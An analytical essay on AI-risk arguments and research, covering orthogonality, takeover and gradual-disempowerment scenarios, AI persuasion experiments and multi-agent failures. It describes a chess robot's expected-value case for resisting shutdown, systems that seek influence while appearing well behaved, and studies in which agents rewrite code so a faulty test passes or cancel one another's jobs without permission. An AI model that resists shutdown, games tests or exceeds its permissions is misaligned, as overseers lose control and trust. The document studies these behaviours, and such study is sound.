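If intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, as Bostrom defined it, the orthogonality thesis follows almost automatically, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A route planner will find the fastest way to a hospital or to a bank that its user wants to rob. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

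Bostrom knew that some philosophers think rationality requires more than good planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to the slightest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. But if intelligence includes judging which goals make sense, the man lacks some intelligence, and we can no longer assume that a machine could be highly intelligent whatever its goals.

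Changing the definition of intelligence doesn't make any machine safer. A paperclip-making machine can plan equally well whether or not we call it intelligent. The disagreement is about whether a system could become extremely good at planning without also acquiring better goals, which no definition can settle.

Even if such a system is possible, it may not be likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it to be probable. A footnote in Bostrom's paper does limit the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible, as opposed to how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal. Developers don't pick goals at random, since they train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of. To estimate how often this training goes wrong,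 we have to study trained systems.

### Reasons to stay switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for a version of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately prevented it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he illustrated self-protection with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, it has a reason to stay on.

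Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because not filing would interfere with their other plans. He also doubted that a modest goal would limit what a machine did to achieve it. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

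Whether such reasons lead to resistance depends on the situation. Suppose the chess robot would play 1,000 more games if left on, and its owner wants to switch it off for an hour, which would make it miss one game. If it resists and fails, the owner will scrap it. The robot will play 999 games if it obeys and an average of 1,000 × p if it resists, where p is the chance that resistance succeeds, so it should resist only if p is above 99.9%. If the owner intends to scrap it anyway, it will play no more games if it obeys, so it should resist even if its chance of success is tiny.

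The robot has the same goal in both cases. Bostrom drew the corresponding lesson that a machine which cooperates because it benefits from doing so may stop as soon as it no longer benefits. This makes good behaviour by a weak system poor evidence of how a powerful one would behave. He also admitted that rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that choose actions for their longer-term effects on a goal, so great skill in a narrow task is not enough to produce the behaviour he described. An ordinary chess program just picks a good move for the current position, and even a very strong one would not try to protect its power supply.

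### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

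They think the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities, only greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of intelligence throughout still leaves one of the premises doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greatly superior general intelligence should be able to as well, which casts doubt on the second premise. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might stay within its task, as a chess program does, which casts doubt on the first. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to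 win the war. To become dangerous, a chess machine would have to think like the general and consider electricity, money and people.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary program that plays Go far better than any today. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

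Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could certainly think about ethics, but it needs a standard to decide whether to change its goal, and the standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it will usually keep its own. It might switch under threat. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because accepting leads to more paperclips.

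This reply assumes that a machine's final goal is fixed firmly enough for the machine to judge every alternative by it, and Häggström admits that this assumption makes his argument partly circular. The reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but he gives that some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they all hold, people might not be safe, because the moral truth could favour replacing humans with happier beings.

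A simpler reply avoids the disputed word. Suppose a system can plan, invent and persuade so much better than people that they can't stop it from achieving its aims. If those aims are harmful, people are in danger whether or not we call the system intelligent. Müller and Cannon could answer that anything so versatile would also reconsider its aims, but being able to think about what other people value doesn't guarantee sharing those values. A good fraudster, for example, understands honesty, loyalty and fear very well, and uses that understanding to choose victims.

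Müller and Cannon are right that a definition based on achieving goals isn't enough to support the whole argument, because skill at a given task doesn't imply the breadth that makes a system hard to control. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage. The main remaining dispute is whether broad ability tends to improve goals, which depends on minds and training methods rather than on how "intelligence" is defined.

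### From a better mind to a decisive lead

A system with harmful aims still needs the power to act on them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A system much better than people at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money could earn resources, steal them or persuade people to hand them over. It could then spend them on computers and research, and use the results to extend its lead until nobody could stop it.

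Whether one system comes to dominate depends heavily on how fast its lead grows. An actor that starts with 1% of the world's resources needs about 99 years to match the rest of the world combined if its resources grow 10% a year and everyone else's grow 5%. It needs less than seven months if its resources double every month while everyone else's stay the same. In the slower case, others have decades to copy its methods, regulate it or unite against it. Dominance by a single system is therefore most plausible after a sudden intelligence explosion in one project.

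Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan question the earlier step from intelligence to power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and attribute most of humanity's power to technology rather than better brains. On this view, people can also use AI to increase their own power, and safety depends on limiting what AI systems control. For example, a model that can produce a plan for moving money out of a company can't carry it out without access to the company's accounts.

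But companies may give an AI access. A firm that lets an AI handle purchasing gives it a budget, and a government that lets one screen applications gives it influence over people's lives. Each decision can be sensible by itself, especially if competitors are doing the same, so an AI could become powerful without seizing anything. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems will remain weak. It also identifies places to intervene, since institutions can withhold access, record how a system uses it, or take it back.

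### Can a machine talk its way to power?

A system that can persuade people can get around these limits by using their access instead of its own. Persuasion is one of the few skills on Bostrom's list that researchers have measured in large experiments.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views about 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

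Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing. How developers trained a model after its initial training on text often mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the more persuasive one also beat two models that were probably much larger. When the researchers added a second model to pick the most promising of at least twelve possible replies, a small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger one.

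Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. When told to use information, the more persuasive GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves didn't seem to add persuasive power, because telling one model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more convincing.

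The importance of information is less certain than these results suggest. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same kind of instruction to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. It made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive, but it reduced OpenAI's GPT-5's effect on the share of people holding the model's position from about 20 percentage points to 11. The models were more persuasive than campaign videos, though the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations had seven turns. General ability is evidently a poor guide to persuasiveness among leading models. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four newest models, although its maker, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult exam of expert knowledge.

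*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then made a tougher comparison, between several leading models and people with strong incentives to win. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The table shows the average shift in opinion each group produced, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

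| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. Forty-three of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

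So the AI's advantage in these conversations seems to come from how much it can write, rather than from a deeper understanding of what persuades people. This ability is less mysterious than that of fictional machines that can talk anybody into anything, but it may be no less useful, since a program that only matches a champion debater can hold thousands of conversations at once.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This result doesn't refute their prediction, because giving a few pence to a respected charity costs little and many people are glad to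 do it. But it does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions to getting people to give money.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants had been paid to talk to strangers in text, so the experiments provide little evidence about how AI would affect a guard or an official who has been trained to be suspicious.

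An AI trying to get one person's password wouldn't need a lasting effect on average opinion. If an approach works on one person in a thousand, and the attempts are independent, trying it on 1,000 people gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. But up to 999 others could report the attempt. Mass persuasion is therefore better suited to elections or fraud, which can succeed despite many failed attempts, than to a secret plan that depends on nobody raising the alarm.

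Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the gains may go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that own those systems and decide what they argue for. In either case, persuasive ability adds to an institution's power without the AI having any goal of its own.

### Many services or one agent

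In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another way to separate great ability from dangerous goals. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, one service might produce drawings, another might test them for weaknesses and a third might estimate the cost, while engineers choose between the results. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep taking on new tasks without any part of it having a long-term plan for the world.

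Drexler's model shows that superhuman ability across many fields doesn't logically require one agent with one goal, although takeover arguments often assume it does. A service that designs a bridge and then stops has much less reason to protect itself or gather resources than a machine that has the goal of building as many bridges as possible forever. However, people could still use the services to do harm, or connect them into an agent.

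The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers to build agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can learn faster by choosing what to try next. Suppose a project has 200 steps that each take a machine one minute, and a person needs five minutes to approve a step. The project takes 20 hours with approval at every step but only 3 hours and 20 minutes without it, and few companies would give up that advantage.

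Partial supervision takes far less time. If a person approves only the ten riskiest steps, the same project takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. So if somebody can tell in advance which steps are risky, competition favours using agents much more strongly than it favours leaving them completely unsupervised.

The agents of 2026 are evidence for Branwen's forecast about the market. Companies sell systems that plan and carry out long projects, and the same general model can write software, search the web or prove a theorem. But the way people use these agents still partly resembles Drexler's design. In the large mathematics projects, for example, the agents worked on small tasks with clear end points, towards a goal that a company had set.

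These systems combine general ability with limited assignments, so neither the single superintelligent agent nor Drexler's collection of specialised services quite describes them. The limits come mostly from instructions, permissions and budgets rather than from the models' abilities. A company can quickly remove them by giving an agent a vaguer goal, a longer deadline and access to a bank account.

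## What dangers remain if intelligence is collective?

In Bostrom's takeover story, one system pulls ahead of everyone else. AI safety researchers have also described futures in which no single machine outthinks humanity, and people lose control to many interacting systems. These accounts don't depend on a solitary mind, but they rest on other assumptions that critics dispute.

### Goals that are easy to score

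Paul Christiano, who doubts that AI ability will jump suddenly, described two such futures in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first begins with the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded.

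Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so companies use it to raise profits and police forces use it to reduce complaints. At first people mostly benefit. Later, companies earn more by manipulating customers than by serving them, and police reduce complaints by suppressing them. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to follow. They then need AI to correct it, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

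In this story, the harm comes from millions of systems that are each good at reaching a simple goal, so none of them has to be superintelligent. The story still depends on the problem-solver model's idea of a well-defined problem, because the machines cause harm by being far better at goals that can be scored than at vague ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan found roughly this imbalance in the agents of 2026.

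Christiano's second story is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever scores well, and these systems would score well because useful work is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour might favour systems that are good at looking well behaved. There might be no visible problem until people depend on so much automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off failures that spread from one system to the next.

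Christiano thought this could happen inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he compared the result to delegating work to 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than their employers and don't want to give the work back.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In the comments on his post, he added that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that the slow decline in the first story would not last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief. Shulman's objection is therefore more about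 how much time people would have to act than about whether they are in danger.

### Competition that no one steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines several firms selling software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and electricity begin to trade with one another, until together they can make almost anything without outside help. One of them develops software that does engineering and improves the management software. The remaining workers retire on generous terms.

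Goods become very cheap, so regulators looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, resources that people need but machines don't.

Critch called the sequence a "production web", and retold it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks and governments trying harder to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition favours whoever produces faster. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and anybody can take the lead. Realigning or shutting down one company would not be enough, because another would take its place.

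In a second story, which requires even less intelligence, two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Quite simple software could do this, because the danger comes from the policy of answering threats with threats.

The main objection to the production web is that an AI that really served a company's shareholders would not destroy their drinking water. It would warn the board and try to negotiate an agreement with other companies. On this view, Critch's story is about many machines with bad goals rather than competition between machines with good ones. Critch answers that boards would tell their AI to stop consulting them because consultation is slow, even though every board wished they would all slow down.

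Much of this disagreement is about how much caution slows a company's growth. Suppose a careless company grows 10% a year. If caution reduces a rival's growth to 9.9%, the careless company will be only about 10% larger after a century, so competition hardly affects the careful one. If caution reduces it to 5%, the careless company will be about 105 times as large, and competition drives the careful one out. Critch's story is most convincing where human checks cause long delays and no law requires every company to carry out those checks.

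### Institutions that stop needing people

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. People influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can do all this work better or more cheaply, institutions can function without people and have less reason to serve them.

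The losses could reinforce one another without anyone planning it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a strike, and the companies can use their wealth to lobby for more automation. If machines also write most of what people read, that writing may change what people want from politics.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that giving decisions to AI could be good if the AI shares human aims, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It adds that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas they might notice a takeover too late. But people can respond only while they have the means to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose those means. A commenter on an online version of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, found the argument more convincing as a warning that a few people will gain most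 of the power. That outcome seems easier to reach, because somebody has to own the machines and the owners have good reason to keep control of them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only processes that make things worse. Societies have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and people who expected to lose their livelihoods would probably organise, so a smooth and unopposed decline is unlikely. But Jedlička expects the conflict itself to be very disruptive and possibly to begin before the most advanced AI arrives.

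### General ability in a group of specialists

Groups of machines could also change when AGI appears and whether anyone notices. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first emerge in a group of agents that each lack it, which they call "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another analyse them and a third trade on the results. A developer who tested each agent separately would find nothing close to AGI. Patchwork AGI resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that nobody has to design the whole.

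Their remedy is to let agents trade inside controlled markets with audits, reputation records and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such a market's boundaries can be more or less permeable, and that if they are fully permeable, the agents are taking part in the human economy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) credits Tomašev and colleagues with the further idea of searching the network of interactions for groups that are merging into an "intelligence core". It adds that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents without them may win customers from agents that have them.

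The agents of late 2026 only partly fit the patchwork picture, because most run on general models. A group of them could still do things that no member could do alone, for instance if one had access to a bank account and another to a laboratory.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared a single AGI with a collective one. According to a summary of the post, a collective may be easier to understand and more flexible, but harder to fine-tune. This is partly because developers have to work out which members to retrain when the group gives a bad result. Ngo thought it unclear which kind people should prefer if developers trained both in the same way. His later essay, *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), described two ways people could lose control. A single AGI might seize power through technological breakthroughs, or several AGIs with bad goals might gain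 influence until they were stronger than both people and the AIs that served people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the ways groups fail into three types. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal get in one another's way. Conflict means agents with different goals leave everyone worse off, as in Critch's accidental war. Collusion means agents cooperate when they shouldn't, so better teamwork among machines isn't always safer for people. One of the paper's case studies is the German petrol market, where pricing software may have kept prices high without any agreement between the stations' owners.

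### How one cheat spreads

Cheating on a task is a much smaller failure than these. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (late 2026) reports 17 experiments on it, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

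About 80% of the agents ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often it cheated.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so agents in the last row were nearly always copying something marked as rejected. Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams that had not yet seen any work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests.

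Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat partly because they take its acceptance as permission. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying probably stayed that high because the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents had cheating neighbours, except for those next to the planted cheater. On the second problem, all 3,055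 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After it had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Eight programmers and a missing safety check

Copies of a well-behaved model can also neglect safety without any bad example to follow. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

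The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

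Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Evidently, a model's results in one kind of team don't reliably predict how it will behave in another.

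Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. The manager had split the program into eight parts, and the programmers were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, finding harm and trying to fix it. The AI that labelled these behaviours knew how each program had performed, which could have biased its labels.

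The remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers chose which teams got them. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. When one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable across models. The explanation was less clear for the news task, but the same combination worked best.

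These agents all had the same job, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people and had to share something, in 77 scenarios of four types. In one type, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a limited overnight budget for AI computing. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

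Other failures had more ordinary causes. Personal assistants placing a group order often checked out before reading a message about what someone needed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% without the rule. Groups also do not necessarily do worse than one agent. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

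These remedies require someone with authority over the whole group. A company can appoint a safety lead or change its checkout software. The rival companies in Critch's story have no common manager, so they would need a law or an agreement instead.

### Copies of one model

Developers who test a model alone can miss all these failures. Vaid recommends tests in which agents can see one another's graded work, and Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest testing a team in the form people will use. In *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources discusses failures in agent interaction separately from failures of governance.

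Adding agents may not add much protection if they all run the same model. If a reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, four reviewers who make independent mistakes will all miss it once in 10,000 cases, but four copies that make exactly the same mistakes will all miss it once in 10, so the extra three add no protection. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure looks like success from outside, because every agent confidently gives the same answer.

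A shared goal would be worse than a shared blind spot. If training gave a model a hidden goal, every copy might have it, and a thousand copies could work towards it without persuading one another. They would then resemble Bostrom's single superintelligence more than a human crowd, in which somebody usually objects or reveals the plan. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Christiano's post, suggested that AI-run companies might merge because identical machines avoid the disagreements that make large human organisations inefficient. A country that allowed this could end up with its whole economy under one AI.

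But copies don't automatically act as one agent. In the computing-budget scenarios, agents running the same GPT model stopped or cut back one another's jobs without permission several times per run, because they were working for different people. An agent's goals depend on its instructions as well as its training. The worry about a single agent therefore fully applies to copies only if they would abandon their separate instructions for a shared goal. None of these experiments tested whether they would.

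A company could use models from several developers to make a shared blind spot or hidden goal less likely. It would then have to check how each model responds to the others' mistakes, because those responses can differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every case where GPT-5.6 Luna would usually have copied the cheat.
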